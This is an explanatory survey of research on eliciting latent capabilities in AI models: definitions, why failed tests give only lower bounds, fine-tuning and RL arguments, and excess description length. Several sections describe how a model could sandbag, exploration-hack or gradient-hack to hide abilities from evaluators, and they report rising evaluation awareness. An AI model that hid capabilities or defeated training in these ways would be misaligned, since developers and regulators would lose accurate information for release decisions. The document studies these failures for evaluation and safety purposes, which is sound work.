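# Predicting When a Trained Model's Latent Capabilities Will Be Elicited

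## What a latent capability is and what a prediction about it must state

A latent capability is an ability that a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model has but does not show under the conditions that anyone has tried so far. For example, the same language model may fail a set of programming problems when a tester only pastes them in, but solve most of them when it can run its code and correct the errors. Elicitation means trying to bring out such abilities, whether through a better prompt, extra software, more computing time or some further training. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities before release, but an ability that the testers miss may appear later when people use the model, so it would help to predict whether a given ability will appear when conditions change.

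### Training and running a model

Developers build a large language model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for non-specialists. The first stage, pre-training, takes the most computation. Over weeks or months, developers train the model on an immense quantity of text and other data, from which it learns general patterns. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions of a certain kind. In reinforcement learning (RL), they reward the model's desirable outputs and penalise the rest, using human judgements or an automatic check.

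Inference means running a trained model. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random. This random choice is called sampling, and it can make the same prompt produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The token budget is the total number of tokens the model may read and write in one attempt at a task. If the budget runs out halfway through a long task, the model fails for a reason that has little to do with its skill.

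Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The conditions of a test therefore matter more than they did when most gains came from larger pre-training runs.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give three definitions that they describe as informal. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively supply the ability. The capability is hidden from a person or organisation if such a prompt exists but they do not know it. An ability can therefore be hidden from an auditor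 but known to a user who happened to find the right wording. To create hidden capabilities for their experiments, they trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password.

In their example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable prompt, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Many prompts fall between the two, such as those that include twenty translated words, notes on common word endings, or access to a search engine. The definition does not settle at which point the prompt, rather than the model, supplies the translations. Common practice does not settle this either. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* counts command lines, internet access and groups of model instances criticising one another as elicitation, and describes elicitation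 as aiming to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. If tools have enhanced an ability, it is no longer clear that the model had it by itself.

The definition also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can elicit. As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, it covers what someone could exploit by sending prompts through a developer's interface, but not what someone could exploit by fine-tuning the model or holding its weights (the numbers that training sets). This is a large omission for a model whose weights anyone can download. "Latent capability" is a broader term that includes these abilities, provided that fine-tuning brings out something already present rather than teaching it.

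An experiment on small image generators shows that a model can have an ability before an ordinary prompt brings it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination absent from the training data. Partway through training, the models drew the wrong thing when asked, but they produced small blue circles when the researchers intervened on their internal representations. This worked well before the ordinary request did. Exaggerating the values in the request, which Park and colleagues call overprompting, also brought the ability out early. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the intervention alone would not show that the models had the ability, because it is not a prompt, and the exaggerated request would show it only if it counts as reasonable.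 Park and colleagues' own definition does not depend on how the tester obtains the output. Both definitions are defensible, so a forecaster has to say which one they are using. The experiment used toy data, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the finding extends to large models.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from the view they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling procedure. But success can be a coincidence. If a model is told to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 plus 34, its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Memorising the answers to a test creates the same problem on a larger scale.

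Their solution comes from the philosophy of human ability: a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for the output is that it was directed at that task, which doesn't imply that the model has a will. They propose a behavioural check for this. The answer should change when a detail that matters to the task changes (24 in place of 23), but not when an irrelevant one does (the phrasing of the sum). Evaluators discard the outputs that fail the check and score the rest, under several sets of conditions. One could run a similar check on the dictionary prompt by swapping two entries in the dictionary. If the model's translations swap as well, it was looking the words up.

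The account has problems, most of which Harding and Sharadin concede. Behaviour alone may not show which explanation is best, and if a model attempts a task on only a narrow range of questions, the conclusion rests on few outputs. The account also has difficulty with a model trained so effectively that it never attempts some task under any prompt, even though it might succeed if it tried.

### Capability and propensity

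This talk of trying points to a second distinction. A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do, as Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

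P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the item and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never lowers that chance. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only inside an "ideal band". Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so both choose wrongly even if their arithmetic is perfect. In tests on six families of language models, they predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

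Refusal is the case that matters most for elicitation. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences makes it attempt harmful tasks less often, but mostly doesn't change whether it succeeds when it does attempt one. A model can therefore score zero either because it cannot do the task or because it declines to, and a different prompt may greatly change the score only in the second case. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes skills from propensities but acknowledges having no precise way to separate them. It instead uses a practical definition, in which a capability is a number tied to particular models, a particular measure of risk and a particular deployment.

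### The form of a prediction

A prediction about elicitation needs the same ties. In its full form it gives a probability p that model M reaches at least score s on task T under elicitation conditions E:

P(score(M, T, E) ≥ s) = p

The elicitation conditions fully describe what the tester does: the access to the model, prompt, tools, token budget, number of attempts, feedback between attempts and any further training. For example, a forecaster might predict a 70% chance that a named model solves at least half of 200 stated problems, given a command line, two million tokens per problem, one attempt at each and no fine-tuning. "The model can write exploits" is not a prediction of this kind, because almost any result could be made to fit it.

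The 70% is the forecaster's confidence in the prediction, which is separate from the model's chance of solving each problem. The model has such a chance because its outputs are sampled. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by this chance under a limit on computation, with one threshold near zero for problems that are practically out of reach and a higher one for those the model solves reliably. The higher threshold keeps lucky guesses from counting as ability. The number of attempts also matters, because more attempts give more chances for a lucky success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, but this is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful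 attempt.

Published results often leave these conditions out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. The paper argues that a capability claim without its conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. Forecasters therefore often cannot tell which E produced a past result.

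### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Suppose that a model's best score under any conditions in some large set is C. Testers try a few of those conditions and record the best result. That result cannot exceed C, apart from sampling luck, and it may be far below it. Trying more conditions can raise the recorded best and can never lower it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the general point: testing behaviour bounds capability from below and gives no upper bound unless the model cooperates. Cooperation can fail through sandbagging, in which a model shows less ability in an evaluation than it has, but it need not come to that, since a clumsy prompt is enough. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. (Even the lower bound needs some care. A high score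 that comes from memorised answers puts no floor under the ability the test was meant to measure.)

A low score is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is stronger evidence the harder the testers looked. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. If the search would find an existing ability 80% of the time, a failed search should lower that estimate to about 8%. If it would find the ability only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. Evaluators rarely know how likely their search was to find the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

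### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a model solves 12% of a set of security problems with a plain prompt, and 31% with a command line and a code interpreter. After the tester fine-tunes it on other problems of the same kind, it solves 64% of the original set with the same tools.

| Conditions (invented) | Score | Gain over plain prompt | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12% | – | 0% |
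| Tools | 31% | 19 points | 37% |
| Tools and fine-tuning | 64% | 52 points | 100% |

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score under one set of conditions and the best score under a stronger, stated set, here 64 − 12 = 52 points. The performance gap recovered is the share of that distance which a method closes:

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (31 − 12) / (64 − 12) = 19/52, or about 37%

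Both figures depend on the ceiling. If a second team later reaches 80%, the gap grows to 68 points and the share recovered with tools falls to 28%, even though the result with tools is the same. The 64% may also include some ability that the fine-tuning taught, in which case the 52-point gap overstates what was latent.

Now suppose three people had made forecasts beforehand. One expected the model to score under 15% with a plain prompt, another expected between 25% and 35% with tools, and the third expected more than 60% after fine-tuning. A newspaper that left out these conditions would report the forecasts as "cannot do it", "does it about a third of the time" and "usually does it", and they would seem to conflict, although all three came true. Which conditions matter depends on whether the worry is a member of the public with a chat window, a customer who can build a scaffold, or someone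 who has the weights.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers have approached the prediction problem in several ways, each suited to a different part of it. They use formal arguments to identify the assumptions under which a failed elicitation attempt would put a ceiling on what a model can do later. Information measures estimate how much a prompt or training run adds, which helps show whether it brought out an ability or taught one. When researchers deliberately hide an ability, they know it is there and can count how often a method finds it, though abilities that nobody hid may behave differently. Experiments that vary an ordinary model's prompt, scaffold, inference budget or training measure how large elicitation gaps are in practice, but the model's true ceiling is unknown. Testing whether anyone can foresee those gaps requires many forecasts recorded before the test and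 compared with the results, because a single outcome is little evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. Dangerous-capability evaluations by developers and governments show which conditions testers try when a release decision is at stake.

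## Arguments for when elicitation sets an upper bound

An evaluator can conclude from a failed elicitation attempt that an ability will not appear in use only by assuming that no user, and nothing else the model encounters in use, will draw out more than the testers did. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can justify this assumption. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything. Redwood Research thinks a developer can sometimes defend a bound, but only for a particular deployment and only with premises that could each be false. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently good testers could in principle bound what human attackers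 would get out of an existing model. Their main doubt is about what a model might do by itself.

### What the bound covers

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a test task that resembles the dangerous task or includes easier parts of it, tries to elicit the best possible performance on the test, and extrapolates from the result to a bound on the risk. Suppose a company is about to sell access to a coding model and worries about how many working exploits customers could write with it each month. The company might test the model on 200 security problems, find that it solves 15 at best, and use that result to estimate a ceiling on monthly exploits. The extrapolation can fail even if the elicitation was perfect. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a 60% score on a standard set of security questions predicts the score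 on other questions from the same set, but real targets do not come from that set.

The third step can have two aims. Human-bounding elicitation is meant to bound what people could get out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to bound what the model might do if some input in deployment triggers behaviour that never appeared in testing. In both cases, the developer cannot test the real user or future behaviour, so it tests a stand-in. The bound holds only if the stand-in is at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

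With human users, this mostly means comparing labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team (testers who play the attackers) of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone terrorists. The comparison is much harder when the attacker is a state, because states keep their abilities secret. Testers may have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model, but Barnett and Thiergart note that an attacker who steals the weights gains the same advantages.

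OpenAI tried this kind of bounding before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. In biology, their training raised several scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition challenges, and its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that chose the best of several actions added no more than four percentage points.

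Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per professional challenge to have a 75% chance of solving it. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system. The same model therefore has a different bound for each attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's capability, since their training data was small and contained no real undiscovered vulnerabilities, and their scaffolds were simple.

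For generalization-bounding elicitation, the developer has to explain why a model would underperform in the test and argue that the test procedure removes the cause. Counting people and skills does not help with this, because a model might do badly on the 200 security problems but well on a customer's real code if something about the real code prompts it to work differently. Redwood Research sets out one argument that the cause is removed for prompting and another for fine-tuning. Both depend on a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same.

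### Prompting a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that developers have trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. It is convenient because developers can test many abilities on the same model. The argument that prompting it is enough to set an upper bound starts with a list of ways the model might have learned to underperform. Its premises are that helpful-only training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely to be present.

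Redwood Research lists three causes. The model might sandbag, an aversion to dangerous tasks might survive the training, or the model might imitate people. For example, when asked to find a security flaw, it might write what a typical programmer would write, although it could do better. Nobody can check that such a list is complete. The list also covers only behaviour that the model has learned, so it leaves out a tester's poor prompt or missing tool. Even if all three premises are true, they do not bound what a more inventive user could achieve.

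Whether helpful-only training removes a cause depends on how widely the resulting behaviour occurs. An aversion to harm probably affects many dangerous tasks, so developers who include a few of these tasks in the training are likely to see the aversion and train it away. Redwood Research calls such behaviour unconcentrated. Strategic sandbagging could be highly concentrated. A model might underperform only on the few tests that decide its release, and the training would then have nothing to correct.

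So the developer has to show by other means that targeted sandbagging is unlikely. The developer can point to evidence that the model cannot work out how to sandbag when asked to, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as expected. If a model sandbagged on a few tasks, the low scores might stand out, and if it sandbagged on many, ordinary training would probably correct the behavior. But this reasoning works only for abilities that testers can predict, because a low score will not look odd if they have no idea how well a model should do.

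When Redwood Research published the argument, it thought that models could barely reason about deceiving an evaluator, so prompting a helpful-only model was enough. That judgement now looks out of date. Hobbhahn (2025), in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that signs of a model recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions from one RL run. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that frontier models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they had enough information about the training, although their tendency to act on such plans limited them. Recognising a test is different from failing it on purpose, but a developer can no longer rule out targeted sandbagging because models are too unsophisticated for it.

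### Fine-tuning on the dangerous task

The developer can instead train the model on the kind of task they are worried about. They split these tasks into a training set and a test set, fine-tune the model on the training set, and measure its performance on the test set. The argument that this sets an upper bound has three premises: a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, the training signal penalises this underperformance, and the penalty removes it on both sets of tasks.

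The first premise seems safe if the developer splits the tasks at random, since a model that holds back on many tasks will almost certainly hold back on some of the training ones. But dangerous tasks take a lot of work to build, and a developer may have only ten. If it assigns five to each set and the model underperforms on exactly one task, there is a 50% chance that this task falls in the test set and is never trained on. If the model underperforms on two, the chance that both fall in the test set is still 22%.

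Developers may also make the training tasks different from the test tasks on purpose, because training a model on tasks very close to the test may teach it the ability they meant to measure. The model might then underperform only on the test. Supervised fine-tuning has a subtler version of this problem even when the tasks match, because the model continues human-written text in training but its own text in the test. Redwood Research passes on the concern that a model able to recognise its own writing could imitate good work during training and still underperform in the test. One remedy is to splice human-written passages into the model's outputs at irregular points, so that it cannot predict which kind of text comes next.

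The second premise, that training penalises underperformance, holds only if people can demonstrate or recognise good work. In supervised fine-tuning, the demonstrations may be worse than what the model could produce by working its own way. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants did, so training such an agent to work like a person might lower its score. RL that relies on human graders has a similar problem if the graders cannot tell a model's best work from its second best. Redwood Research replies that people can spend a week demonstrating or checking something that a model does in five minutes, so this may become a general problem only when models are far better than people. Barnett and Thiergart are less reassured, because if a model could find kinds of security flaw that nobody has discovered,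 developers would have no examples to train it on.

An automatic check avoids part of this difficulty, because a program can confirm that an exploit works even if nobody understands how the model found it. But many dangerous tasks have no such check. For example, a plan for a months-long operation may look good to every grader and still fail.

The last premise is that the penalty removes the underperformance. The case for it is that "do not hold back" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples. If a model fails because it reasons that it ought to fail, training can improve its score just by removing that reasoning. But developers may have only a handful of good demonstrations, and training may not remove rare lapses. If a model holds back on one training task in 200, fixing this can raise its average score by at most half a percentage point, so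 there is little pressure to fix it, even though a single success on the wrong task could be what matters. Fine-tuning may also fail to elicit some abilities. For example, a model might learn over a month of use by extending habits it picked up over shorter periods, and developers might have no practical way to train month-long learning directly.

Much of this departs from an earlier argument by Evan Hubinger, who asked what a model would have to do to defeat each kind of test. A model can defeat plain prompting just by answering badly. To defeat RL, it must avoid ever trying the strategies that would earn a reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. To defeat supervised fine-tuning on tasks drawn from the same source as the test, it must interfere with the training process itself, for instance by arranging to fail badly whenever an update changes its goals. This is called gradient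 hacking, and probably only a very capable model with detailed knowledge of its own workings could do it. On this view, supervised fine-tuning is the most trustworthy of the three, as long as people can supply the examples.

Redwood Research agrees that gradient hacking is possible but worries more about "boring failures", such as too few demonstrations or demonstrations of the wrong strategy. These failures can occur even when a developer has ruled out scheming by the model. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question. Researchers have begun to test these premises on models with deliberately hidden abilities.

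### Why reinforcement learning depends on occasional success

RL needs no demonstrations, only a way to score attempts, which makes it attractive when people can recognise good work but cannot produce it. Its weakness is that it can only reinforce what the model already does now and then. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group average:

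advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of its group

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 15/16, and each failure has an advantage of −1/16. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts in all. If the model succeeds once in every 100 attempts, the expected number of successes is 160, spread over about 149 problems. If it succeeds once in every 10,000 attempts, the expected number is 1.6, and the chance of no success at all is (1 − 0.0001)^16,000, or about 0.20. (These calculations hold the success rate fixed, but in a real run early successes would raise it.) Having no successes would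 leave nothing to reinforce, and even one or two may have little effect. The developer would see a flat score with so few successes and might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from RL post-training, describes a run on a task so far beyond the model's ability that the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 training steps.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of the limit. They compare how likely the best model that training could reach is to give a certain response with how likely the starting model is to give it. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient:

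C = max over prompts x and responses y of P_best(y | x) / P_start(y | x)

If the best model would give some answer half the time and the starting model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio for that answer is 5,000. Foster and colleagues show that the number of samples an algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to C, up to a cap that depends on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. This holds for every algorithm in their framework, including those that deliberately search for new kinds of answer. The framework covers a simplified class of models, roughly those in which training adjusts only the last layer, so the result supports the general argument but doesn't give a sample count for a real language model.

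The limit applies to a particular task and reward, and a developer can change both. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model never found a correct path with any of four RL methods, including three meant to help when rewards are scarce. But when they added networks with five branches of five points to the training data, the model learned to solve the harder networks with the simplest of the four methods. Networks with two branches, or with branches two points long, did not help when used alone. The model learned shortcuts that worked only on those networks.

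Partial credit can have a similar effect. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which a model never passed every test, so an all-or-nothing reward gave it nothing to learn from. Rewarding the model for the share of tests it passed let it start learning, and its pass@k eventually rose by nearly 100 percentage points. A developer who had stopped at the all-or-nothing reward would have set a bound of zero on tasks that the same model could learn to solve almost completely. The result doesn't show whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, but it matters either way to someone worried about what users could do by fine-tuning.

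A model might also keep its success rate near zero by exploration hacking. In one experiment by Jang and colleagues, RL failed to bring out an ability that fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored. Redwood Research suggests that supervisors could tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does so. If performance still looked suspiciously poor, people could write better actions and use them as supervised training data. This requires them to know a good strategy, but when people choose RL, they often don't know one. Supervised fine-tuning and RL therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses, but neither helps much with an ability that people cannot demonstrate and that the model almost never shows during training.

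### Why a bound expires

Even if a deployed model's weights never change, the ways of eliciting its capabilities usually do, as people publish better prompts, scaffolds and training methods. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows (memory-handling flaws). A later scaffold called Project Naptime raised this to 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. An upper bound based on the first result would have been far too low for anyone who had the new scaffold.

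A red team can read the same publications as an attacker, so new elicitation methods need not put it at a disadvantage, but its earlier results do not account for those methods. Redwood Research proposes that developers forecast how much elicitation will improve and repeat their evaluations as methods advance. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test and its developer considers 50% dangerous. If new methods add five points every three months, the model will reach 50% in 18 months. If a single scaffold adds 66 points, as Naptime did, the model will pass 50% as soon as someone publishes the scaffold. Repeating the evaluation helps only if the developer can still restrict the model's use or withdraw it.

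A developer that has released the weights can do neither. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not recall its open-weight gpt-oss models in the same way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and report more than three million monthly downloads of the larger gpt-oss model. An upper bound on an open-weight model's capabilities has to hold against every method that anyone invents while copies remain in use, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

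Developers rarely try to establish even a short-lived bound of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. They note that a fine-tuning attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also say that researchers poorly understand how far simple modifications can raise an open model's abilities above its advertised level.

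Wallace and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking how much gpt-oss adds to what other open models already offer. A better scaffold would probably help those models too, so the difference in scores may stay accurate for longer than any absolute score. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so the comparison, if anything, overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. But they warn that a series of releases that each add only a little could still push open models past a dangerous level of capability.

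## How to tell eliciting an ability from teaching it

How much fine-tuning it takes to raise a model's score depends largely on whether the model already has the ability. In a hypothetical case, two models each solve 12% of a set of chemistry problems. The first learned the chemistry in pre-training but answers every problem with a general explanation, and fine-tuning it on twenty worked solutions raises its score to 60%. The second never learned the chemistry and needs 50,000 worked solutions to reach the same score. A tester who sees only the 12% scores cannot tell the models apart, and would forecast the same result for both if a customer fine-tuned them on a small budget.

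Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability. Teaching an ability the model lacks takes more information, and they expect the amount needed to be more predictable.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between supervised fine-tuning and RL does not settle whether training elicited an ability or taught it. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while RL that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

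### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

Park and colleagues trained image generators five times in an early experiment. In every run, intervening on the model's internal representations produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary requests started working at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. The interventions failed before about 6,000 steps, which suggests that they depended on something the models had learned by then.

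Park and colleagues also took the component that reads requests out of a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of the same model. With this component, ordinary requests began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions had. The earlier versions could apparently already draw the picture but had not learned to connect the request to it. If language models are similar, eliciting an ability may take little training because the model only has to learn this connection.

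More training does not always enable a model to use a latent ability on request. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a model trained for two million steps never learned to produce images of women wearing hats when prompted, although interventions made it do so. But these interventions require the tester to know how the model represents features such as colour or headwear, which is much harder to discover for a complex ability in a large language model. Researchers studying language models have instead measured how little training it takes to bring out an ability.

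### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure this in bits. A model's loss on a training question is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. On a yes/no question, a model that assigns the correct answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit, and one that assigns it 93% has a loss of about 0.1 bits. The loss is also the length of the shortest code for the answer that someone could build from the model's predictions.

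Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's prediction, and both train their copies on it. She then codes the second answer with the updated model, and so on. The higher the probability the model assigns to an answer, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, so everything the training added can be described in the total number of bits she sent.

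Some of these bits describe noise that even the trained model cannot predict. Excess description length (EDL) removes them by subtracting what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source. If training makes several passes over the data, the sum includes only losses from the first pass, but later passes can still raise EDL by lowering L_test.

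EDL is non-negative in expectation if the examples are independent draws from one source and no update is expected to worsen the model's loss on new examples. The second condition can fail if the learning rate (the size of each update) is too large or the model memorises its training data. A negative average then means training has made the model worse at the task. A single run can also be slightly negative by chance.

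Suppose two models each train on 100 yes/no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit, and both end with a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after one question, while the second model's loss falls steadily over all 100.

| | Loss drops after one example | Loss falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sending the answers | 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits | 100 × 0.55 = 55 bits |
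| Cost under the final model | 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits | 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits |
| EDL | 0.9 bits | 45 bits |

The two models perform equally well before training and equally well after it, but training gave the second 50 times as much information. It seems to have elicited an ability in the first model and taught one to the second.

Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can have such a large effect by describing a learner that is choosing between several rules. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and for a certain question seven of them give the answer "no" and one gives "yes". If the correct answer is "yes", seeing it provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information and leaves only one rule, which the model can then apply to every later question. A pre-trained model may be in a similar position. It could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2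 × 2", and a single example shows which kind of reply the tester wants.

A low EDL is a sign of elicitation only if performance also improves a lot. Training on random answers gives an EDL of about zero, since they teach nothing that helps with new questions. EDL can also understate what a model learned about rare cases. If a dangerous technique appears in 1% of the test questions, and learning it saves 1 bit on each of those, the average improvement is only 0.01 bits per question. A tester worried about that technique would need a test set of questions about it.

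The result also depends on how the tester trains the model. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the loss falls more slowly and more of the early answers take many bits to send. Slow training could therefore make a latent ability look absent. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence informative, because training methods differ in efficiency, but they advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks.

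### How EDL changes with more data

A single EDL value is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In the toy case where the loss drops after one example, EDL per example is 0.9/n, which falls from the start, whereas in a simple model of teaching it rises first.

The teaching model assumes that a task consists of K separate concepts and that each training example involves one of them at random. The learner predicts badly on a concept until it has seen one example of it, and from then on its loss on that concept is lower by Δ bits. This gives approximately:

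EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1 bit, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits for 10 training examples, peaks at 0.30 bits for 179, and falls to 0.10 bits for 1,000. Ten examples cover at most a tenth of the concepts, so the learner still fails most test questions. Its final loss is barely lower than its starting loss, which keeps EDL small. With 1,000 examples, almost every concept has appeared, and most of the examples repeat what the learner has already learned.

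EDL per example thus falls in both cases once there is plenty of data. A tester who started with 1,000 examples and only added more would see the same downward trend whether the ability was latent or missing. To tell the two apart, the tester has to include training sets too small to cover the task, and may not know in advance how small that is.

Learning the answer format can also make eliciting and teaching harder to tell apart. If answers must take the form "The answer is X", a model may learn this phrase from a few examples, and EDL per example may fall for a while even though the model has not begun to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

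They also summarise experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in which EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation and rose at first for teaching. In the most convincing experiments, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, so they knew the skill was present. A later task that needed the skill then took roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn, and EDL per token switched from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

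*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports the same contrast for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits. Its controlled experiments also link these patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Other researchers have found that a little fine-tuning restores abilities that were locked behind a password, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' models, or that were supposedly removed.

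Many dangerous tasks would be harder to classify. A model might already know how to read source code and write scripts but be unable to find one kind of memory flaw. Training it to exploit software would then elicit the first two skills and teach the third, and EDL would give one total for all three. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that real learning is more entangled than in their toy models, and that the framework does not yet cover RL.

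EDL also measures training that has already happened, so a tester who wanted to use it for prediction would have to run some small training jobs and extrapolate. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether the trend in EDL can reliably predict the best performance a model could reach.

### Counting parameters and program length

Another approach is to limit how many of a model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which several of the same researchers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, trained small random selections of parameters. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny share of the billions in a typical model, recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship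 between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered across model families, sizes and types of task.

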